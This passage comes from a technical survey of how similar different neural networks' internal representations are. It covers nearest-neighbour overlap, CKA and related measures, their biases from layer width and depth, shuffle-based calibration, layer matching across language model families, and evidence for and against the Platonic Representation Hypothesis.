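The news text for which Llama and Gemma shared seven of ten neighbours would contribute 0.7 to this average. Distorting the distances does not change the score as long as every input keeps the same set of neighbours. The score does depend on *k* and *n*, so an mKNN score is hard to interpret without both. An input's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a large collection than in a small one, so matching them is a finer test. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared vision models with language models on images and their captions. With *k* = 10, the median overlap fell from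 0.091 on 256 images to 0.0085 on 16,384. But the medians for *k* = 10 and *k* = 100 agreed to within 4% when *k* was the same fraction of *n*.

### Five inputs in two small models

In the following example, models A and B each have activations of two numbers. Their activations are identical for the first four inputs, but for the fifth, model B's activation is shifted far in a direction that model A does not use.

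| Input | Activation in A | Activation in B | Nearest neighbour in A | Nearest neighbour in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−5, 0) | (−5, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (−3, 0) | (−3, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | (1, 0) | (1, 20) | 3 | 3 |

With *k* = 1, mKNN is 1, which is perfect agreement. For CKA, we first centre the columns. The first column already has a mean of zero, and B's second column becomes −4, −4, −4, −4, 16. The only nonzero entry of *X*ᵀ*X* is then 60, those of *Y*ᵀ*X* are 60 and 20, and *Y*ᵀ*Y* has the entries 60, 20, 20 and 320. So

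CKA = (60² + 20²) / (60 × √(60² + 20² + 20² + 320²)) = 4,000 / (60 × 326.8) ≈ 0.20.

The other measures, on the same ten activations, give the following results.

| Measure | Result | Value for perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|
| mKNN, *k* = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| mKNN, *k* = 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of the variance | 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA, keeping 80% of the variance | 0.18 | 1 |
| RSA, straight-line distance | 0.24 | 1 |
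| Linear CKA | 0.20 | 1 |
| Procrustes *d*², after scaling | 1.16 | 0 |

SVCCA gives a score of 1 when it keeps both of B's directions, because B's first coordinate still contains everything in A. But the fifth input's displacement accounts for most of B's variance, so if SVCCA keeps only enough directions to explain 80% of the variance, it keeps little besides that displacement and the score drops sharply. The mKNN score similarly depends on the arbitrary choice of *k*.

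Whether the two models count as similar depends on the purpose. A probe that reads the first coordinate gives the same five scores in both models, so a CKA of 0.20 is no reason to avoid transferring it. But if B's next layer uses the second coordinate, the perfect mKNN does not reflect an important difference. CKA can also be the higher of the two measures. Suppose the inputs form two tight clusters that are far apart. Rearranging the inputs within each cluster changes many nearest neighbours, but CKA stays close to 1 because the distance between the clusters dominates it.

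### Earlier doubts about CKA

If we moved the fifth input further and further away, CKA would fall towards 1/48, or about 0.02, although the other four inputs still matched exactly. This follows from a theorem in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022), which gives the limit of CKA when one or more of the inputs move far away in any direction. The move has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of the move. Davari and colleagues also altered networks to raise or lower CKA, often with little effect on what the networks did.

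An outlier can also raise the score. If the same input has an enormous activation in both models, its dot products dominate both lists, and CKA is near 1 regardless of the other inputs. In many language models, the marker at the start of a text is such an outlier. A study that includes the marker's activations may measure little else, which is another reason to use the last token of each text instead.

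CKA can also miss changes that matter. Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, which are the directions in which activations vary independently, starting with those of least variance. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the usual distance between two copies of BERT trained from different random starts. CKA did not detect the deletions until 97% of the components were gone. By then, the accuracy of a probe that classified sentiment as positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. Procrustes distance detected the deletions when about 85% of the components were gone and the probe's accuracy was 70%.

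A weighted version of CCA responded earlier still, at about 55%, but failed a different test. It rated layer 7 of one copy of BERT as further from layer 7 of another copy than from any other layer of the first copy. Ding and colleagues found that Procrustes distance was the best compromise overall. No measure did better than chance on one set of tests of whether similar activations go with similar performance on unfamiliar data.

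### How width raises the score

A more basic problem is that some similarity scores are well above zero even when two models have nothing in common, and this baseline depends on the models' size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) separates two such biases, one from the width of the layers and one from the number of layers.

The width bias comes from the dot products of inputs with themselves. Suppose that both models produce independent Gaussian noise with *d* numbers per input and the same variance in every direction, a property called isotropy. Each input's dot product with itself is then about *d* in both models. Dot products between different inputs are positive or negative at random, with a typical size of √*d*. When CKA multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, the products for different inputs tend to cancel out,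 but the *n* self-products are all positive and contribute about *n* × *d*². The squared length of each list is about *n* × *d*² + *n*² × *d*. Hence

CKA ≈ *nd*² / (*nd*² + *n*²*d*) = *d*/(*n* + *d*).

Two layers of independent random noise, each 4,096 dimensions wide, have an expected similarity score of 0.8 when compared on 1,024 inputs. Lowering that score to 0.05 would take about 78,000 inputs. The bias is also larger for wider models. If one of the layers is only 1,024 dimensions wide, the expected score falls to about 0.63. A series of increasingly wide models would therefore appear to grow more alike.

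Murphy and colleagues showed this effect in real data by comparing image networks with recordings of people's brains as they looked at the same images. For one kind of recording, magnetoencephalography, CKA was just as high after they shuffled which recording went with which image. They recommend a debiased version of CKA, which leaves out the self-products and averages zero for unrelated data. Width can also exaggerate a real similarity. Gröger and colleagues studied a simple model of two representations with a partly shared signal. They proved that if the number of inputs stays the same, ordinary CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, however weak the signal.

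Real activations are not isotropic, so a width of 4,096 does not by itself imply a starting level of 0.8. Most of their variance lies in far fewer directions. The participation ratio measures this effective dimension. If *λ*₁, *λ*₂, … are the variances along the principal components, it is

PR = (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + …)² / (*λ*₁² + *λ*₂² + …),

which equals the number of directions if all have the same variance, and is close to 1 if a single direction dominates. Shi and colleagues give the exact average of CKA over all random pairings of the inputs as √(PR of *X* × PR of *Y*)/(*n* − 1). Two layers with an effective dimension of 100 would thus start at about 0.10 on 1,024 inputs, whatever their width. That is much lower than 0.8 but still not zero, and it differs from layer to layer as well as between models.

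When two models have nothing in common, their expected mKNN score doesn't depend on their width. Each of an input's *k* neighbours in one model has a *k*/(*n* − 1) chance of being among its *k* neighbours in the other, which is about 0.01 for *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,024. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations, RSA also stayed near zero, while Procrustes distance had a width bias like CKA's.

### How depth raises the score

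Researchers often don't know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. The more pairs they compare, the higher that score tends to be by chance. Two models with 32 layers each give 1,024 pairs. If each pair of unrelated layers independently had a 1% chance of exceeding some score, at least one of ten pairs would exceed it about 10% of the time, and at least one of 1,024 pairs would almost always exceed it.

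The layers of a real model are not independent, because each adds only a modest update to the residual stream. There are therefore effectively fewer comparisons than pairs, but adding layers still tends to raise the maximum. Gröger and colleagues derive an upper limit that holds with or without independence. If a single unrelated pair has an average score of *μ* and fluctuations of size *σ*, the expected maximum over *M* pairs is at most *μ* + *C* × *σ* × √(log *M*), where *C* is a constant. This limit grows slowly with *M*, but in a simulation with pure noise, they found clearly higher maximum CKA scores for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Larger models are usually both deeper and wider, so a plot of raw best-layer CKA against model size combines the two biases.

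### Null calibration

Gröger and colleagues correct for both biases by measuring how high a score the same procedure gives when the inputs are mismatched. This correction works for any similarity measure and doesn't require a formula for the measure's baseline score.

1. Compute the statistic to be reported, such as the highest CKA over all pairs of layers. Call it *T*.
2. Shuffle the inputs of the second model, so that the first model's activation for one text is paired with the second model's activation for another. Use the same shuffle in every layer.
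3. Recompute the whole statistic on the mismatched data, including the search for the best pair of layers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times, with a new shuffle each time.
5. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in order and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold *τ*. With 200 shuffles there are 201 scores, and *τ* is the 191st.
6. Rescale, so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect similarity remains 1:

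*T*(calibrated) = max((*T* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), 0).

If the raw score is 0.85 and the threshold is 0.80, the calibrated score is 0.05/0.20, or 0.25. With a threshold of 0.10, the same raw score would become 0.83. The shuffle preserves each model's activations, including their width, outliers and uneven variance, and breaks only the pairing between the two models' activations. The extra computation is modest because a shuffle only reorders the dot products within each model, without changing their values. For linear CKA, 200 shuffles took about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old graphics card.

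Each shuffle has to repeat the search for the best layer, because picking the best of many scores can produce a high score even when the layers are unrelated. With a threshold set for one pair of layers, about 5% of unrelated pairs pass. Among 1,024 unrelated pairs we should expect about 51 to pass, and the highest-scoring pair nearly always will. Repeating the search means that the real maximum is compared with other maxima. Using the same shuffle for all layers also preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers of the second model, so the shuffled search has the same effective number of comparisons as the real one.

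The procedure assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several paragraphs from each of a hundred documents, shuffling them freely destroys the grouping, and the threshold may be too low. Gröger and colleagues advise shuffling only in ways that preserve such groups. A score above the threshold indicates only that the layers are related in some way, which is a weak requirement for two models trained on human text.

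Shi and colleagues found another problem with calibrating a maximum. The threshold follows the largest starting level among all pairs of layers, which belongs to the layers with the highest effective dimension, and these may not be the layers that match best. Suppose that two small models have a best score of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.1, while two larger models have a best score of 0.6 but contain some high-dimensional layers that raise the threshold to 0.5. The calibrated scores are then 0.44 for the small models and 0.20 for the larger ones, which reverses their order. Debiased CKA and mKNN largely avoid this problem because their starting levels are the same for every pair of layers (zero, for debiased CKA). This affects the evidence on whether models become more alike as they improve, since in Gröger and colleagues' analysis calibration removed most of that trend from CKA but not from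 mKNN.

### Similar activations and what a model does with them

Even a perfectly calibrated score does not show whether either model uses the structure they share. All five measures take only activations as input and ignore the weights of the later layers, which determine what happens to those activations. In the example with five inputs, B's next layer might use only the first coordinate, and the models could then go on to do the same thing. If it used only the second, B would use nothing it shares with A. Every score in the table would be the same in both cases.

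*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared CKA values with stitching results in image networks. It found that the two could differ considerably, and that CKA values were harder to interpret because they have no intuitive meaning. A CKA of 0.7, for example, does not mean that 70% of anything is shared. To learn what information a model can use, researchers have to alter its activations or stitch it to another model.

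## Do layers at the same relative depth match across families?

If two models go through the same stages, a layer a third of the way up one should resemble a layer about a third of the way up the other, and resemble the other's last layers much less. A single similarity score for each pair of models can't show this, so researchers have to score every pair of layers.

Wolfram and Schein compared layers across 24 open-weight models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes Falcon. The models have 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and 16 to 80 layers. All are transformers except Falcon Mamba, a state-space model. They ran the same 2,048 web texts through each model and recorded the last token's activation after every layer. They then computed the nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN, with *k* = 10) for every pair of layers in every pair of models.

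### How to read a layer-by-layer matrix

The scores for two models form a matrix with a row for each layer of one and a column for each layer of the other. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers and Llama-3.1-8B has 32, so their matrix has 1,344 cells. With only three layers per model and invented numbers, a matrix might look like this:

| | Early layer of B | Middle layer of B | Late layer of B |
|---|---|---|---|
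| Early layer of A | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Middle layer of A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Late layer of A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The high values run along the diagonal, which means that layers at corresponding depths group the texts in similar ways. The low values elsewhere mean that this grouping changes with depth. If every cell were 0.5, the two models would be more alike on average, but no layer of A would match one layer of B better than another.

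Wolfram and Schein found the diagonal throughout their collection. For the news text mentioned earlier, the neighbours shared by layer 10 of Llama and layer 20 of Gemma often mentioned Twitter. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six of the text's ten neighbours, but none of Llama's neighbours at layer 30 were on its list at layer 10. A conspicuous feature of the texts could explain why two models have similar neighbours at one depth, but not why both lists later change to include many of the same new neighbours.

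Two layers would share about 0.5% of their neighbours by chance. The best-matching pairs shared far more, and they matched about as well in the middle of the stack, where agreement is most informative, as at the ends.

Matching layers are only roughly at the same relative depth, however. Layer 10 of Llama is at a relative depth of 0.31 and layer 20 of Gemma at 0.48. When Wolfram and Schein compared the 32-layer Mistral-7B with the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B, the early layers matched almost one to one, although the same layer number is at a different relative depth in each model. Layer 15 is nearly halfway through Mistral but less than a fifth of the way through the larger model. Many of the larger model's middle layers corresponded to just a few of Mistral's. Wolfram and Schein suggest that processing the input may take a similar number of layers in any model, while smaller models use fewer layers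 for the more abstract work that follows.

### How strong is the statistical evidence?

To test for a diagonal, Wolfram and Schein compared the average score in a band of cells around it with the average elsewhere. If the deeper model has *n* layers and the shallower one *m*, the band contains every cell that pairs layer *i* of the deeper model with layer *j* of the shallower one such that

*j* ≤ *i* ≤ *j* + *n* − *m*.

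The average was higher inside the band for every pair of models. An ordinary t-test gave *p*-values of at most 0.0000008, but it treats the cells as independent. They are not, because neighbouring layers are alike and so give similar scores. Wolfram and Schein therefore also used a block bootstrap:

1. Take all the overlapping 5 × 5 blocks of cells in the real matrix.
2. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, and assemble them into a new matrix of the original size.
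3. Compute the difference between the averages inside and outside the band.
4. Repeat this 100,000 times. The *p*-value is the share of scrambled matrices in which the difference is at least as large as in the real one.

Adjacent cells in the scrambled matrices still resemble each other, but any large-scale pattern is lost. The highest *p*-value for any pair of models was 0.005, or 0.015 with 10 × 10 blocks. Because every pair passed the usual threshold of 0.05, we can claim that every pair has a diagonal without further correcting for the number of tests.

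The test is easier to pass when the models differ in depth, because the band is wider. If the deeper model has *n* layers and the other has *m*, the band covers (*n* − *m* + 1)/*n* of the matrix. That is 3% for two 32-layer models, 26% for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 61% for Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B. For the last pair, a significant result mainly means that the early layers of one model do not match the late layers of the other. The test is therefore better evidence for a common order than for a match at exactly the same relative depth.

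### Does the diagonal depend on the texts and the measure?

The diagonal also appeared with film reviews, and it remained even when Wolfram and Schein counted only the nearest neighbour. But when one model was given passages from English books and the other their German translations, the overlap was lower, the diagonal was weak, and the best matches were in the middle layers.

When the inputs were random strings of letters, digits and punctuation, the models still shared neighbours, but the diagonal disappeared. Both early and late layers grouped the strings by their last few characters, so the early layers of one model matched the late layers of another. The middle layers did not match. Trained models can therefore overlap heavily without matching by depth, and the measure does not automatically produce a diagonal.

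Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, affected layer similarity only on some inputs. On web text, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B matched at all depths. On prompts that test whether a model follows instructions, their later layers were much less similar.

The result also depends on how layers are matched. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, compared Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 models, using activations averaged over all the tokens of each prompt. When they let each layer choose its best match independently, they found no clear diagonal, whether they matched individual coordinates, predicted one layer linearly from another or used representational similarity analysis. A diagonal emerged when they matched all the layers jointly and required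 every layer to be used equally. This requirement prevents a few layers from being the best match for everything, but it doesn't force the layers to match in order.

Shah and Khosla then shuffled the matches between layers. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models, the correlation between predicted and actual activations fell only from 0.383 to 0.374. By this measure, little of the information that one model's layers contain about the other's is specific to matching depths.

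### Similarity on reasoning problems

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) examined whether models that represent a problem similarly also reason about it similarly. They used 16 instruction-tuned models from eight families, although the main results come from the 14 with at most 14 billion parameters. They drew 800 problems in equal numbers from four benchmarks covering mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. They measured ordinary CKA at the last token of the prompt and averaged it over the 91 pairs of models.

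Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the first point where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before this point and only 0.274 after it. They conclude that models take in a problem in similar ways but produce their answers differently. However, the model may not determine its answer at the point where a probe can first predict correctness. The paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in a separate comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

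The drop seems to conflict with Wolfram and Schein's finding that late layers match about as well as early ones. The studies used different measures, and the inputs may also explain some of the conflict. The two versions of Gemma also differed mainly in their late layers, and only when the prompts gave instructions.

Usama and Chang also found that models were more alike on problems that most of them failed. CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. The pattern also held for neighbour overlap and for the two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. They attribute it to attention, which was more diffuse on hard problems and so might blur the differences between models, but this evidence is only correlational.

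The pattern looks weaker when the benchmarks are considered separately. CKA was higher on hard problems than on easy ones by 0.110 in science, 0.084 for misconceptions and only 0.007 for everyday situations, and it was lower by 0.122 in mathematics. These four differences average 0.02, compared with 0.067 when the benchmarks are pooled. Much of the pooled difference may therefore arise because the hard and easy problems contain different mixes of benchmarks.

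Finally, Usama and Chang tested whether the models share information about their own correctness, and whether they use it. Probes trained to predict whether one model would be right were 66% accurate on other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probes read changed 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in a larger one. This fits their view that models can share information without using it, although the probes detected little shared information.

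### Untrained models

Usama and Chang report the result that most directly challenges the idea that similarity between models is learned. They compared the models with copies whose weights were random, and found that the average CKA was higher between untrained models (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612). They conclude that training makes models less similar, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and shared data.

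Part of the 0.864 probably comes from the width bias of ordinary CKA. On 800 inputs, this bias would give evenly spread random noise of width 4,096 a score of about 0.84. Training tends to concentrate the variation in fewer directions, which lowers this baseline, so the trained and untrained scores have different baselines.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison with debiased CKA, which removes this bias. Across seven models from several families and 200 questions, the order reversed, with trained models scoring 0.69 on average and untrained ones 0.46. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) found that the order can depend on the measure even for a single pair of models, Qwen2-0.5B and Google's FLAN-T5.

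| Study | Measure | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usama and Chang | Ordinary CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Usama and Chang | Neighbour overlap | 0.592 | 0.435 |
| Tang and colleagues | Debiased CKA | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | Ordinary CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | Neighbour overlap | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

Cárdenas Piepereit's figures are weak evidence on their own. They come from one pair of models and 24 pairs of concepts, and ordinary CKA is severely biased with so few inputs.

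Width bias can't explain everything, because Usama and Chang's untrained models still scored far above chance on neighbour overlap, which doesn't have that bias. In *To Align or Not To Align*, Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026) also found substantial overlap, about 0.35, between untrained language models from different families when they averaged activations over all tokens and used the best-matching layers. Such overlap probably occurs because even random layers preserve some information about their input. Texts that share many tokens can stay close together in any untrained model, and problems from four differently formatted benchmarks may fall into the same four groups in each.

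Given these baselines, a high raw score, such as a CKA of 0.8, is not enough to show learned similarity. But the baselines do not show that trained models are alike because they started out alike. Gröger and colleagues found that two untrained copies of models from the same family shared 40–80% of their neighbours, whereas trained and untrained models shared only 20–40%. Training had replaced much of the original structure, so agreement between trained models can't simply be left over from it.

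The overlap before training may still affect the overlap afterwards. The two correlated strongly across pairs of language model families (*r* = 0.91). But developers who choose similar architectures may also choose similar data and training methods, and the correlation does not separate these influences.

The baseline's high average doesn't by itself explain Wolfram and Schein's diagonal, because a high average is compatible with any pattern. Untrained models might produce a matrix in which every cell is equally high. They might instead produce a diagonal, because each random attention block mixes a little more of the earlier text into the last token's activation, and that activation's neighbours could then shift with depth in much the same way in every model.

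To settle this, researchers could give the 24 models random weights, run them on the same 2,048 texts and apply the same test to the full matrices. If the diagonal disappeared, training must produce it. If it were just as strong, the architecture alone could explain it, and if it were weaker, the difference would show how much training adds. No published study appears to have done this. The existing baselines report only averages, selected depths or the best-matching layers, which can't show whether the diagonal is present.

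Two of Wolfram and Schein's results suggest that architecture alone does not explain the diagonal. The diagonal disappeared on random strings even though the architectures were the same, and it was present in every comparison with Falcon Mamba, which has no attention. But random strings also lack the repeated words that could produce a diagonal in untrained models, so neither result can replace the control.

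### Shared data, tokenizers and distillation

Even if training produces the diagonal, models may match because they learned from the same material. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) notes that Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo all draw on overlapping collections of web pages, code, books and Wikipedia. It says that separating the effects of shared data from those of shared structure in the world is an open question. Researchers can't vary one while holding the other fixed in commercial models, but they can in small models they train themselves.

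*Convergent Evolution* (2026) tested how training text affects the way a model represents numbers by altering the text while keeping the same 300-million-parameter transformer and training algorithm. Periodic patterns appeared in the number embeddings under every alteration. But the finer geometry, which lets a probe read a number's remainder after division, weakened as the text lost information about which tokens occur together. The architecture alone therefore did not determine this geometry.

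Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, tested whether models need to share a vocabulary to represent sentences similarly. They built pairs of artificial languages in which each sentence is generated from one hidden symbol through four rounds of splitting. The two languages had the same rules for the first rounds but different rules and symbols for the later ones, so a sentence and its translation had the same abstract structure but no tokens in common. Even when Doshi and colleagues trained a separate transformer on each language, the two models represented translated sentences similarly in their middle layers, and less so near the input and output. The similarity was stronger when the languages shared more rules.

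The middle layers can thus match without a shared vocabulary, at least in this setting, although the data still had a common structure. This resembles Wolfram and Schein's result with English and German books. Doshi and colleagues also found that making the models deeper stretched the same profile over more layers. However, they compared each layer only with its counterpart at the same depth, so their results do not show that layers at different depths match less well.

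Training on the same data does not guarantee agreement either. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compared the predictions of models that differed only in their random seed. The models came to agree on frequent words and function words such as "the", but their predictions for other tokens could differ more after training than before. Untrained models make similar predictions because they have not yet learned which words are likely, so their initial agreement means little.

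A shared tokenizer is less likely to explain matches between families, since families usually use different tokenizers. Usama and Chang found a CKA of 0.000 between embedding layers and took this as evidence that tokenizers do not cause the similarity. But the activations there depend only on the last token, so if every prompt ended with the same token, they would be identical for all the problems, leaving no variation to compare. Training the same model on the same text with two different tokenizers would be a better test.

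Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, could also make models from different companies alike. But to explain a diagonal in every pair, it would have to link all the developers, directly or through a common source. Researchers could measure its effect by training two copies of a model, one on human text and one on a teacher model's text, and comparing each copy with the teacher.

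Tang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. For each text and layer, they recorded how large the layer's update was relative to the activation, how this changed from the previous layer, and how far the activation had moved since the embedding. They subtracted the average over all texts, so the profile shows which texts a layer changes unusually much or little. Among 56 models, profiles at matching relative depths had an average similarity of 0.887 within a family and 0.248 between families. Distilled models in the collection still matched the models whose weights they started from.

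Debiased CKA separated families much less clearly. On that measure, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B was slightly closer to Qwen2.5-7B than to its own instruction-tuned version. Models can therefore arrange their inputs similarly even when their layers make noticeably different updates.

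## Are models converging on one representation as they improve?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that models are becoming more alike as they improve, even when they learn from entirely different kinds of data. They hypothesise that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Here the shadows are images and sentences, from which models gradually recover the world that produced them. If the hypothesis is right, model families that match only loosely today should have more in common in the future.

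### The evidence from images and captions

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. The models that did well on many visual tasks had similar nearest neighbours, while the weaker models varied more.

They then compared vision models with language models. Because no single input suits both, they gave the vision model 1,024 images from Wikipedia and the language model the images' captions. Neighbour overlap (mKNN, with *k* = 10) counts how many of an image's ten nearest images have captions that are also among the ten nearest to its own caption. For each pair of models, they reported the best-matching pair of layers.

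Language models that predicted text better had representations more similar to those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also had representations more similar to those of language models. Language models whose representations were more similar to those of DINOv2, a vision model that Meta trained without captions, tended to do better on tests of common sense and arithmetic.

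The highest overlap was only about 0.16, on a scale where chance is 0.01 and perfect agreement is 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or a real difference between the models. More detailed captions raised the overlap, so some of the gap probably comes from details that captions leave out. Image and text models may never share some content, since no image clearly conveys a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech".

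### Why might models converge?

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. The first is that models learn more and more tasks, and fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few. The second is greater capacity, because if a best representation exists, two large networks are more likely to find it, whereas two small ones may settle on different approximations. But large networks can also fit the same data in more ways, so the third proposed cause is a bias towards simple solutions, which would favour one solution over the others. This bias comes partly from how networks learn and partly from deliberate measures such as weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

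More tasks may not be enough without such a bias. A linear readout can undo any invertible linear map of the activations, including one that changes which inputs are neighbours. Two models that differ by such a map can give the same answers, so adding tasks with linear readouts cannot rule out either model. Shi and colleagues examined this in linear autoencoders, small networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. When they trained pairs of these networks without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, none of the 48 pairs agreed closely on neighbours, distances or CKA, however many examples they used. In this simple case, adding weight decay made agreement reliable from 4,096 examples onwards.

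Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which convergence can be proved. It consists of separate events, each with exactly one image and one sentence. A learner sees pairs of images, or pairs of sentences, and has to tell pairs that occurred close together in time from random pairs. Under mild conditions, the best solution gives the observations *a* and *b* activations with the dot product

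*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))] + *c*,

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability of the two occurring together and *c* is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI). If lightning and thunder each have a probability of 0.1, they would occur together with a probability of 0.01 by chance. If the actual probability is 0.05, their PMI is log 5, or about 1.6.

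Images of lightning and thunder occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences, so both learners arrive at the same dot products, apart from *c*. The squared distance between two activations is

*f*(*a*) · *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*) · *f*(*b*) − 2*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*),

in which *c* cancels out. The two learners therefore agree on every distance, which is a much stronger result than sharing some neighbours.

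Some real data support this mechanism. When Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in images, the result resembled both an arrangement learned from text and human colour perception. But Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that the mechanism explains convergence in general. Co-occurrence statistics may differ between datasets and between images and text. Activations with a few thousand numbers can reproduce the PMI of billions of items only if the PMI table has a special structure, and the researchers know of no evidence that it does. It is also unclear why the result should apply to language models, which do not learn by sorting pairs.

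*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves convergence for another idealised group of models. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to produce similar activations for two views of the same thing. If the views are two independent observations of one scene, such as two captions, JEPAs for images and for text learn the same representation up to a rotation. If both views come from one caption, they also share its choice of words. The model may then use some of its dimensions to represent wording, which no image model can match. Next-token prediction has this problem because it pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation.

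They tested the theory by training a text model with 109 million parameters on pairs of descriptions of the same image. It reached an overlap of 0.184 with DINOv2 on the Wikipedia captions, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, which is about 660 times larger. Training on these pairs also required 42 times fewer samples than next-token prediction on the same texts to reach the same overlap. Agreement with vision models therefore depends heavily on the training objective, and a model can agree more with them without being more capable overall.

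### Neighbours but not distances

The idealised learners represent the same distances, but mKNN compares only nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with several measures on 204 pairs of vision and language models. They calibrated each score against mismatched images and captions, then calculated how strongly it correlated with the language models' capability.

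| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

After calibration, measures that depend on all the distances between inputs lost much of their trend, while neighbour overlap kept it. Even among nearby inputs, the distances did not agree. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern between video and language models. They proposed replacing the original claim with an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are close to which others. They describe it as a refinement, because models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours, but not the reverse.

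### Larger collections and newer models

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also questioned the evidence from neighbours. In a collection of only 1,024 images, two models may pick the same neighbour because there is nothing closer. In a larger collection, a vision model might reasonably match a photograph of a car with one of another car in the same pose, while a language model might just as reasonably match the photograph's caption with one about the same make of car.

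To test this, they searched for neighbours of the original 1,024 items in larger and larger collections. The overlap at *k* = 10 between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection reached 15 million items. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so increasing the collection size does not by itself eliminate overlap.

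The overlap between images and text stayed stable when *k* was kept at a hundredth of the collection. But a hundredth of 15 million is 150,000 neighbours, so this indicates agreement only on broad categories. The neighbourhoods in the earlier studies were proportionally just as broad, because they used ten neighbours out of 1,024 items. The trend with capability also depended on *k*. With a million items, better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 at *k* = 10, but they did at *k* = 10,000.

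Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the disagreement. Koepke and colleagues used a Gemini model to write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs, and agreement between images and text stopped improving at 100–250 words. Measured by CKA, which mostly reflects the few directions of greatest variation, this agreement was 83–92% of the agreement between two good vision models. It was only 51–58% when measured by representational similarity analysis, which compares the order of all distances.

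Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continue the original trend on the Wikipedia captions. They fitted a line to the models that Huh and colleagues had used and extended it to stronger ones. When they measured capability by four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 less accurately than their average agreement would have, and agreement appeared to level off. The trend partly continued when they measured capability by text prediction or common sense, but many recent models already score close to the maximum on such tests.

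Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the result also depends on the captions. They took 21 language models, including recent ones, and correlated each model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, with its neighbour overlap with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The correlation was 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so clean and informative captions may matter more than long ones. Neighbour overlap did not correlate significantly with mathematics scores.

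The two studies are compatible because they address different questions. Herbst and colleagues tested for a correlation across older and newer models together, which can exist even if agreement has levelled off among the newest. Their results do show that noisy captions can hide some of the trend.

### Does a larger structure converge?

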